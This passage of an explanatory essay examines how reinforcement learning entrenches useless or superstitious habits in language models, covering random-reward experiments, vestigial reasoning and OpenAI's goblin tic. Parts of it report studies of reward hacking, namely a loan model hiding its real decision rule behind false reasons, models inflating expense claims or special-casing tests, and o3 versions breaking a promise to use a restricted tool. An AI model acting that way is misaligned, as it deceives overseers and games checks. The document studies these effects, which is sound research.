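A coin toss doesn't depend on an answer's content, so every answer in the group has the same expected advantage. The group's advantages add up to zero, so each expected advantage E[Aᵢ] must be zero, whether or not the coin is fair. With a fair coin, for example, if four answers score 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite scores, 0, 1, 0 and 1, are equally likely and reverse every sign, so the advantages cancel on average.

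When a good model is rewarded at random, most of the answers rewarded are right, but Shao and colleagues point out that most of the answers GRPO penalizes are right too. The share of right answers among those rewarded therefore can't explain why random rewards help the model.

Even if random pushes on a model average zero, they can accumulate by chance in a single run, as in the drift model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that average behavior across many runs can also change, because equal and opposite pushes on a model's parameters need not have equal and opposite effects on its behavior. Suppose a model has a habit with a probability of 0.9, and training raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds by 1 with equal chance. The probability rises to 0.96 or falls to 0.77. The average is 0.86, so random pushes of this kind tend to weaken a habit that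 is already common. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the common habit of writing code became stronger.

### Clipping and model strength

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's cap on changes in a token's probability, which was 20 percent in their training. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 percent since the model wrote the answers, a positive advantage no longer raises it, but a negative one still lowers it. After a fall of more than 20 percent, only positive advantages have an effect.

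A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and training can easily cross either one. At a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits the token's rise. It still helps the token recover from a large fall. Over many updates, this could favor whatever the model was already likely to write, including code.

To test the idea, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. None produced a dependable gain, while runs with clipping improved consistently. But two of the methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third only switched clipping off, and its results varied widely between runs, with some doing very well. Clipping may therefore make gains more consistent without being necessary for them.

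Chen and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the effect of clipping under random rewards and concluded that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They found that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but that predictability alone does not make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so such gains are not unique to Qwen2.5-Math.

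Their explanation is that stronger models have fewer wrong answers to reward by chance. If a model gives 16 answers, a fair coin rewards two wrong ones on average when 12 are right, and six when only four are right. This could explain why random rewards do less damage to a strong model, but it is less clear why they would improve one, since about half of the right answers also go unrewarded.

### Memorized problems and low starting scores

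The large gain on MATH-500 may partly reflect memorization. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems given only the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's training data probably included many of the test problems. Wu and colleagues, who investigated this contamination, also generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards produced lasting gains and random rewards did not.

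In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan and colleagues propose that faulty rewards switch the model from general reasoning to recalling stored answers. They intervened in the network and found evidence that its middle layers retrieve the answers and later layers adapt to them. Recall would explain why the gains nearly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, though those problems are also harder. Recall alone does not explain why the model wrote more code.

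The gains may also be partly an artifact of how researchers measure them. Chen and colleagues attribute this view to Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, since prompting requires no training.

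Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not clearly pass that test with random rewards. Random rewards raised its score from 49.4 percent with its default prompt to about 71 percent, but the untrained model scored 68.8 percent when Shao and colleagues put a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin before each problem. Changing the prompt could therefore produce most of that gain without any training, so the low starting score makes random rewards look more effective than they were. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in ability.

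### Two models, the same answers and the same coin tosses

The model-strength explanation concerns the answers a model writes. Mao and colleagues tested whether the model that learns from those answers also matters. They used two published snapshots from the training of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion parameters. The first was saved at the end of general training, which was mostly on web pages. The second was saved 5 billion tokens later, after the developers had switched to a selected mixture of data that included arithmetic problems.

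Each copy wrote four answers to each of 500 simple arithmetic word problems, and the researchers scored every answer by coin toss. They then trained both copies on both sets of answers, so both saw the same text with the same rewards. They did this 16 times, with new answers and tosses each time, and tested the trained copies on 200 other problems. The medians in the table come from the published scores of the individual runs.

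| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy that learned | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Median accuracy after | Best run | Runs that gained over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 2.75% | 9.5% | 0 of 16 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 11.5% | 80.0% | 3 of 16 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 4.5% | 14.0% | 2 of 16 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 19.0% | 57.0% | 6 of 16 |

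On each set of answers, the later copy gained more on average. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both copies, so it cannot explain why one gained more. Some difference between the copies must have mattered, but Mao and colleagues did not identify it. Clipping cannot explain the gains either, because their training did not use it.

When the later copy learned from the earlier copy's answers, however, the average gain depended heavily on one run that reached 80 percent. Without that run, the average gain would have been 0.4 points instead of 4.5, and the median run ended two points below the starting score. Mao and colleagues had planned six statistical tests, and only one result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. It showed that the later copy's score changed more with the earlier copy's answers, by an average of 13.6 points compared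 with 1.8. This measure counts losses as well as gains, so the evidence for greater improvement is weaker than the evidence for greater change.

The comparison also depends on how one scores the answers. The earlier copy often answered a problem and then invented another, and the scoring program could count a number in the invented problem as the answer. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier copy began at 41.5 percent and the later one at 14.5 percent, which reversed their order. Training with random rewards then lowered the earlier copy's average to 28.8 or 21.2 percent, depending on the answers used, and raised the later copy's to 38.4 or 39.3 percent.

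Mao and colleagues had not validated the second scoring rule, and they caution that neither rule cleanly separates mathematical ability from how a model presents its answers. But the results show that the earlier copy was more responsive than the table suggests.

### Best runs and typical runs

In a larger experiment, Mao and colleagues trained 37 saved copies of OLMo-2, each on answers it wrote during that training. They trained each copy eight times with random rewards and four times with correct ones. A very early copy barely improved with either kind of reward. The copy from the end of general training gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. The copy saved 5 billion tokens later gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards.

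Mao and colleagues call these stages "dormant", "receptive" and "autodidactic", or self-taught. Despite its name, the last stage did not bring dependable improvement without guidance. Of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average, four ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent and four between 2.5 and 17.5 percent. Average results for the 12 copies from this later phase ranged from a gain of 26.8 points to a loss of 11.8.

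Those 12 copies averaged 18.5 percent at the start and 22.2 percent at the end. Of their 96 runs with random rewards, 39 improved, 56 got worse and one stayed the same. With correct rewards, 45 of 48 runs ended above 90 percent.

Several of the paper's graphs plot the best run for each copy. The best of eight runs can score high even when the typical run has lost accuracy, and adding runs tends to raise the maximum without improving the method. For the last copy in the series, Mao and colleagues extended the test to 32 runs. The best reached 78 percent, but the median was 6.75 percent, well below the starting score of about 20.5 percent.

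High scores often did not last, either. In the later phase, 35 runs reached at least 50 percent at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 still scored that high at the end. All 15 fell below 50 percent when the scorer required the answer in the format the prompt requested.

Group size could affect how much results vary between runs. Mao and colleagues calculate that random rewards produce updates with about 1.76 times the variance in groups of four answers as in groups of eight, other things being equal. In one comparison, five of 15 runs with groups of four gained more than ten points, while none of the 15 with groups of eight did. But in an earlier series of 1,224 runs, the rates were similar, at 11.4 and 10.9 percent, so the smaller comparison may have exaggerated the difference.

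These larger experiments included clipping, but it could rarely take effect. In the three main sets of runs, about 0.24 percent of training steps contained any token outside the permitted range. In the 55-run study that compared group sizes, no step contained one, and some runs still made large gains. Shao and colleagues made eight updates for each batch of answers, which gives probabilities more time to move outside the range. This may be one reason their runs improved more consistently.

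### Training on meaningless questions

If random rewards carry no information, any useful guidance must come from the model or from the text it is given during training. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, while the other used an entirely random prompt. They trained the last OLMo-2 copy 32 times on each version and tested it on real problems.

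Half of the runs with the instruction changed by more than ten points. Four runs gained that much, and the best rose from about 20 to 68.5 percent, but eight ended at 5 percent or less, and the average fell to 17.5 percent. With entirely random prompts and no instruction, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent throughout training.

The instruction seems to have made the model's mathematical behavior easier to change, for better or worse. The comparison does not fully isolate the instruction's effect, because the researchers also removed digits and words such as "solve" from the entirely random prompts. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. Its final scores ranged from 0 to 91.5 percent with the instruction and from 43 to 51 percent without it. Of the eight Llama-3.1-8B runs with the instruction, one reached 64 percent and three collapsed, and the average score fell.

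Training on real arithmetic problems worked no better than training on nonsense. With the same instruction, the same OLMo-2 copy averaged 14.0 percent after training on the arithmetic problems and 23.3 percent after training on unrelated questions from a general-knowledge test. The subject of the prompts seemed to matter more in work by Clay and colleagues that Mao and colleagues summarize. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical. When the prompts came from a broad collection of conversations, its score on one math test barely improved and its score on another fell.

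### Pigeons and coin tosses

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the best case for a parallel with the pigeons. Most pigeons turned to behavior typical of their species when food arrived on a timer, and this model wrote more of the code it already favored when it was rewarded at random. In both cases, the learner's existing tendencies help explain a habit that the reward did not require. If clipping caused the increase in code, it was not accidental reinforcement, because the training method favored behavior that was already likely. If a chance pattern in the random rewards caused it, code use should have fallen in some other runs.

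OLMo-2 fits the parallel less well. The later copy marked its final answer with a special symbol or box 93.5 percent of the time before training, but only 47.4 percent of the time on average after training on its own answers with random rewards. Random rewards weakened a strong habit, as the log-odds calculation would predict.

The four most successful runs from that copy in the larger experiment also differed from one another. One used an answer marker every time, one used it about half the time and two never did. Since the coin toss did not depend on the marker, these differences look more like the individual rituals Skinner described than like behavior typical of a species. However, these runs were selected for their high scores, and dropping the marker may have accompanied some other change that helped.

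Rewards also affect pigeons and language models differently. Food makes a hungry pigeon peck and search even when the food does not strengthen any behavior. A score of 1 never appears in the text that a language model reads, so the score cannot directly prompt any behavior.

GRPO also penalizes answers that score below their group's average, whereas a timed feeder only gives rewards. When rewards are random, GRPO reinforces common habits by chance more often than rare ones, as in Skinner's feedback loop, but it also penalizes them by chance more often.

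Because of the penalties, random scores can also undo what a model has learned. In five runs, Mao and colleagues gave OLMo-2 correct rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the next 450. Three runs finished with large gains. The other two reached 78.5 and 90.5 percent, but then fell to 1 and 3 percent.

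## Reasoning reinforced because the answer was right

Developers who train language models on mathematics or programming normally give rewards for correct answers rather than at random. But Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *RREDCoT* that this training still spreads the reward evenly over the whole text, including useless steps, and that the reasoning before an answer can run to thousands of tokens.

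Suppose a model solves a word problem either by setting up an equation or by guessing. After choosing its method it sometimes writes "Let's be systematic", which has no effect on the result. GRPO samples four answers:

| Answer | Method | Contains the phrase | Result | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equation | Yes | Right | +1 |
| 2 | Equation | Yes | Right | +1 |
| 3 | Guess | Yes | Wrong | −1 |
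| 4 | Guess | No | Wrong | −1 |

Answers 1 and 2 make the phrase more probable, and answer 3 makes it less probable. Answer 4 also makes it more probable, because training penalizes leaving the phrase out. Overall, the phrase becomes more probable even though it did not help solve the problem.

If the phrase is equally common after both methods, this gain is an accident of sampling. Other groups will produce equally large decreases, so averaging over many groups removes the error.

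Averaging over more answers doesn't stop the phrase from spreading if it tends to accompany the better method. Suppose the model uses equations half the time and guesses the other half, and equations give the right answer 80 percent of the time and guesses 20 percent. The phrase follows 80 percent of the equations and 40 percent of the guesses. Answers with the phrase are then right 60 percent of the time, and answers without it 35 percent. As training replaces guesses with equations, the phrase spreads from 60 to 80 percent of all answers.

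The phrase still doesn't earn anything. The difference between the two success rates, 0.25, looks like a contingency, but it drops to zero among answers that use the same method. On average, training therefore leaves the phrase in 80 percent of the equation answers. It spreads because equations spread, much as a harmless gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one on a chromosome. Once all the answers are right, every advantage is zero and nothing removes the phrase. (In a real network the same parameters produce many different phrases, so strengthening the equations could also change how often this one follows them, in either direction.)

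### The loan officer's reasons

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) argues that much of what trained models write before answering is left over in this way. The title compares such passages to organs that evolution has left behind. Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), in which Arditi and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to decide on applications for a $5,000 loan.

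Each application listed the person's age, sex, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write an analysis and then "approve" or "reject". It could earn up to 2 points for the correct decision and up to 1 more for following the format. Its stated task was to judge whether the applicant would repay, but under the hidden rule the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

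The model learned the rule within about 150 steps of GRPO and followed it in about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new cases. It gave other reasons for its decisions, never nationality. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 percent of its responses, compared with 42.8 percent before training, mostly where it summarized the application. When two applications differed only in nationality, the model described a $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

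Biddulph's explanation is that early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, and the reward strengthens whatever reasoning came before the approval. Meanwhile, the model learns to go straight from nationality to decision in a single forward pass, which is one run of the network to produce one token. Reasoning that mentions nationality then gets no more reward than reasoning that doesn't, so the mixture of the two stays as it was at that point.

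Reasoning that went with correct answers before training should become more common, whether or not it produced them. Arditi and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they tried other hidden rules. The model cited the relevant attribute more often after training if using it had tended to accompany correct answers, and less often if using it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Biddulph illustrates the second case with a rule to approve only people who spend more than they earn. A model that brings up income will usually favor applicants with a surplus and be wrong, so training reinforces reasoning that ignores income or plays it down. The changes Arditi and colleagues found were modest, and a second language model judged which attributes the reasoning used, which was often a matter of interpretation.

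To test whether the trained model needed its written analysis, Arditi followed Biddulph's suggestion and forced it to give its recommendation immediately. The model followed the rule 73.6 percent of the time with the original instructions and 81.3 percent of the time when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format.

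That conclusion is too strong. Guessing would be right about half the time, so without its reasoning the model kept only about 48 to 63 percent of its advantage over guessing. Arditi and colleagues had also run a test whose result is evidence against the conclusion. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model decide again with the same reasoning. About 85 percent of the decisions stayed the same. The model was mostly following what it had written, even though this now meant breaking the rule.

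The two results are compatible if the model has two ways to reach a decision. It can often decide directly from nationality, but when the written analysis supports a different decision, the model usually follows the analysis. The remarks about the shortfall gave a false explanation, but the model still relied on them to reach its final decision. They were therefore not superstitious in the sense used here, because different remarks would have changed the decision and the reward.

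### Objections to the leftover account

Commenters on Biddulph's post doubted that useless reasoning would survive if developers penalized length, since padding would then lower the model's reward. Biddulph agrees that a penalty would probably remove the useless reasoning, but warns that a model under pressure to be brief might learn to pack hidden meanings into fewer words.

Another commenter objected that many problems are too hard for a single forward pass. A model cannot skip the reasoning in a 20-line proof if it needs line 12 to find line 13. Biddulph replied that a model might work out five lines in one pass and still write all 20. In that case only part of the text would be useless, so deleting all of it would be a poor test.

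A third commenter described an experiment that fits the leftover account better than the loan decisions do. A model filed expense claims, earning more reward for larger claims but losing reward if it openly planned to lie. It learned to write innocent reasoning and then inflate the figures, and it kept inflating them when the commenter scrambled or deleted the reasoning. But the penalty applied to the reasoning, so this wasn't training on outcomes alone. The commenter also hadn't managed to produce a dishonest behavior that needed planning and still avoided the penalty.

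### Repeated and meaningless words

OpenAI's o3 model produced unreadable reasoning, with strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a comment on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, Biddulph doubts that this was a more efficient language, since an efficient writer would not repeat a word several times in a row, and compares it to the way languages drift. Nothing in the reward required ordinary English, so o3's writing gradually moved away from it.

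Meta's developers reported a pattern in training a coding model that looks more like accidental reinforcement. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could become more common again after some successful attempts happened to contain it.

The odd words may also help the model without meaning anything. Each extra token gives the network another forward pass before it answers, which it could use for calculations unrelated to the word itself. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. The study shows that filler can be useful, but it doesn't show that o3's odd words were. DeepSeek's developers found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance, so mixing languages may have helped it a little.

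A small loss of accuracy after deleting the odd words is hard to interpret. The words might have helped the model reach the answer, or the model might do worse because the edited text is unlike any it had trained on. Biddulph's forced-answer test has the same weakness.

Models trained by reinforcement often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test of whether this habit helps. The researchers found an internal signal that precedes the interruptions and removed it. The models then interrupted themselves about half as often and were right just as often, on both math and other problems. At least half of the interruptions therefore seem to have been unnecessary. The rest could still have been useful, since the intervention left them in place.

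### Honest answers that taught cheating

Reasoning reinforced along with an answer can do harm even if training reinforces only good answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave a model programming problems that each included an incorrect test case. An honest program fails that test, but a dishonest one passes by treating the test's input as a special case.

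The researchers collected answers under instructions that encouraged cheating. They used a language model to find and discard the answers that cheated, then checked many of the rest by hand and removed two or three more. They trained the model on the 146 honest answers that remained, with those instructions removed. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more than before.

The answers were honest, but the reasoning that preceded them often focused on the tests. According to an analysis that Azarbal and colleagues added later, 50 percent of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, 32 percent stated that the model intended to pass the tests, and 20 percent noted that one of the tests was wrong. Training made this kind of reasoning more common. The researchers had filtered out dishonest programs, so in the training data this reasoning always led to an honest one. On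 new problems, where nobody filtered the answers, it sometimes led to cheating.

The model had probably also been giving mostly honest answers already, so 146 more could teach it a good deal about reasoning but little about answers. Explicit thoughts about tests may not explain the whole effect, though. Half the passages never mentioned a test, and seven of the ten that one researcher sampled looked innocuous. The instructions to cheat could have affected the wording in subtler ways.

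The result also depends on training without penalties. The researchers trained the model to imitate the filtered answers, which strengthened everything in them. GRPO would have penalized the cheating answers and the reasoning that led to them, which should counteract some of the effect. Reasoning about cheating was also common here only because the researchers had instructed the model to cheat.

Azarbal and other collaborators have since reversed the procedure. They collect answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior, then train the model to give those answers under instructions more tolerant of it. The reasoning that comes with a good answer was therefore produced under instructions that favored good behavior.

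### Reasoning that makes no difference

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured on a larger scale whether models use the reasoning they write. They cut a model's reasoning off after k tokens, made it answer at once and recorded pₖ, the probability of the answer it had eventually given with the full reasoning of T tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

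CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + ... + JS(p_T, p_T)],

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are (here, whether or not the model gives that answer). If the model is already sure of its answer at the first token, every term is close to zero. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through, CIR is about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms.

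A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to follow. Another language model predicts the answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question together. The score is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those the model had mostly settled on its answer before it began to reason. On a task that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

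Training the same model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well on the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, with accuracy 5.3 percentage points higher on average than after training with reasoning. On the other tasks, accuracy was 18 points higher after training with reasoning. The reward thus preserved useful reasoning on tasks that needed it but did not eliminate useless reasoning on the rest.

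Most of this useless text probably persisted through training without being reinforced. The instructions asked for reasoning, so the model would have written some anyway. Tasks where the reasoning was unimportant at the end of training also tended to be ones where it was unimportant at the start (the rank correlation between first and last scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency). But on the 19 tasks where causal importance fell, the model most likely learned to find the answer directly, which made reasoning that had once helped redundant, much as Biddulph proposed.

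Two remedies worked. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. After 64 examples and the usual reinforcement learning, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. With enough examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30 percent to between 50 and 63 percent. The other remedy needed no examples. It added the causal importance or sufficiency score to the reward, so that useful reasoning earned a reward that padding did not. This generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

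### Credit for parts of the reasoning

Ielanskyi and colleagues changed how training divides the reward. Their method, RREDCoT, splits the reasoning into segments and estimates after each one how likely the model is to reach the known correct answer. A segment's credit depends on how much it changes that estimate.

Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 20 percent at the start, still 20 percent after a stock phrase, 70 percent after the model sets up an equation and 90 percent after the arithmetic. The equation gets 71 percent of the credit, the arithmetic gets 29 percent and the phrase gets none. The full method adds a similar term for how much closer each segment brings the model to a reference solution.

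The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, for 500 steps with this method and with ordinary GRPO. The table gives its accuracy on three years of the AIME competition and two other sets of math problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
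| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five tests, but only by small margins. An AIME competition has 30 problems and the model answered each eight times, so the lead on the 2026 problems is about eight answers out of 240. The method also took 1.5 to 2 times as much computing, and it needs a reference solution or some other hint about the steps toward the answer.

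Ielanskyi and colleagues did not check whether useless phrases became rarer. Their method should reduce the kind of error in the four-answer example, where a phrase was reinforced by chance. It would help less with a phrase that regularly accompanies a good way of solving the problem. Giving the phrase no credit does not penalize it, so it can still become more common along with the equations.

### What lets a trait spread

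Training can make many traits more common, including useless phrases. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent. They check it in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* (2026), describes one such trait, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. It leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In this toy model, the model being trained either reasons about the reward in each environment or relies on a local trick, such as a rule of thumb for one type of puzzle. The approach it uses more often improves faster. Success in one environment also strengthens the same kind of reasoning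 in others, by an amount that depends on how similar the environments are.

Suppose a success strengthens general reasoning by 1 unit in the environment where it occurs and by 0.1 in every other environment, while a local trick gains 1 unit only in its own environment. With one environment, the two gain equally. With 50, general reasoning gains 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 units in each environment for every unit that the trick gains. Reward-seeking, as a form of general reasoning, can then overtake local tricks even if it was rare at the start, though the rarer it was, the more environments this takes.

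The same reasoning suggests that training on varied problems should discourage many useless habits. A phrase may accompany success on one kind of problem and failure on another, so its correlations with success partly cancel. But a phrase that accompanies a generally useful method could spread with it to all kinds of problems.

The toy model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as local tricks do. It also assumes that getting better at a task through one of these approaches doesn't help with the other, which its author considers unrealistic. One commenter noted that the model attaches no penalty to skills. Another noted that arithmetic also works across many environments without being reward-seeking, so varied environments may favor ordinary competence just as much.

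In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A model that pursues reward behaves identically to one that does what its users want as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to find a way to tell the two apart.

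They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first copy uses it in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points toward the graders' preference. A model that ignored both groups' preferences would have a gap of zero, however often it used the style.

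Across three features of coding style, the gap tended to grow from early to late versions when the documents set the grader against either users or OpenAI's leadership. It stayed small when the documents set two other parties against each other. Training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

The late version's honesty also depended more on the grader its documents described. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the described grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behavior changed much less.

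Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on a model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The model's gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 without that training.

The trend in o3 is nearly the reverse of superstition. A superstitious pigeon keeps repeating a movement that has no effect on its food, whereas the later versions of o3 changed their behavior according to what they had learned about the reward. But the experiment followed only one training run and did not vary the diversity of the training, so it doesn't test the toy model's prediction about variety. It also doesn't show that the later versions had fewer useless habits. Even a model that closely follows its grader's preferences may keep writing a stock phrase if the phrase doesn't affect the reward.

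## Rewards that AI companies gave by mistake

Researchers chose many of the faulty rewards described so far in order to study their effects. In 2026, three AI companies reported that they had given faulty rewards by accident. OpenAI had been rewarding answers that mentioned goblins. Anthropic and Google had each included a model's written reasoning in the scoring, which both companies try to avoid.

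### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. This did not look alarming at the time, because no test score had dropped and a single "little goblin" in an answer did no harm.

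A few months later, mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4. Many appeared in answers to users who had selected "Nerdy", a personality setting whose instructions asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that setting.

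The instructions may explain part of this difference, since they called for playful language. But mentions had also increased from one model to the next, which made the company suspect its training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

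Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in answers written with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them.

OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts, and developers often use their own models' answers as examples. A habit that one model learned from a reward can therefore pass to the next by imitation. OpenAI found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

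The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but mentions rose again compared with GPT-5.4.

### What the company measured and what it inferred

| Step in the explanation | What OpenAI measured | What OpenAI inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favored creatures | Higher scores for answers with creature words in 76.2% of datasets | The reward made creatures more common in Nerdy answers |
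| The habit spread to other answers | A nearly equal proportional rise with and without the Nerdy instructions | Training on Nerdy answers also changed the model's other answers |
| Later training reinforced it | Many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Imitating earlier answers made the model more likely to mention creatures |

The audit compared answers to the same task, so differences between tasks cannot explain the higher scores, but a difference in style could. Suppose half the answers to a task are playful and score 0.8, and the other half are plain and score 0.4. Goblins appear in 10 percent of the playful answers and 1 percent of the plain ones but have no effect on the score. Answers with goblins then average 0.76 and answers without them 0.59. An audit would show higher scores for answers with goblins, although only playfulness raised the score.

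OpenAI describes the reward in two ways. It writes that it unknowingly gave especially high rewards for metaphors with creatures. But in its outline of the feedback loop, the reward goes to a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a tic. OpenAI doesn't report testing which description is right. It could have done so by scoring the same answer twice, once with the goblin and once with an ordinary comparison in its place, as researchers have done with jargon and lists in reward models.

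The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy answers to others is better. One would expect nearly equal proportional increases if training changed something that the model uses with or without the Nerdy instructions. Suppose "goblin" has a 1 percent chance of appearing in a Nerdy answer and a 0.01 percent chance in any other, and training raises the logarithm of the odds by 1 in both cases. The chances become 2.67 and 0.027 percent, both about 2.7 times as high as before. In absolute terms, the increase outside Nerdy answers is about a hundred times smaller, so it would be easy to overlook.

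Another reward could have favored creatures in ordinary answers at the same time. Training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but the company does not report doing so.

The role of imitation is the least certain part of the explanation. The fine-tuning data contained the creature words, and training a model on text that contains a word normally makes the model more likely to use it. But the count alone does not show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from those examples rather than from other parts of its training.

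### Whether the goblins were superstitious

If mentioning creatures directly raised the Nerdy reward, then mentioning goblins in a Nerdy answer was no more superstitious than a dog barking because it gets biscuits for barking. In that case, the reward was misspecified, and the model learned the behavior it reinforced.

If only playfulness was rewarded, the goblins were incidental behavior and would have spread along with the playful style, much as a useless phrase can spread along with a good method of solving problems. This kind of spread has a limit. In the example above, goblins start out in 5.5 percent of all answers and stop increasing at 10 percent, once every answer is playful. The growth from model to model is easier to explain if mentioning goblins was itself rewarded, but imitation or an increasingly playful style could also have contributed.

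Mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy setting are closer to superstition, because the Nerdy reward never applied there. Unless another reward favored mentioning creatures, the habit persisted without affecting the reward, which is enough to make it superstitious in the sense used here.

The model mentioned goblins in ordinary answers because it had carried over a habit from a setting where answers with goblins earned a reward. Accidental reinforcement is the wrong explanation, since the goblins in ordinary answers did not need to coincide with a reward. The monkeys that treated unranked pictures as if they had an order may have done something similar, after years of earning water with ranked ones.

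Once the habit had spread, ordinary training would not have removed it unless mentioning goblins lowered the score. Users may have found the goblins annoying, but their annoyance changes the model only if it affects a reward or the choice of training examples.

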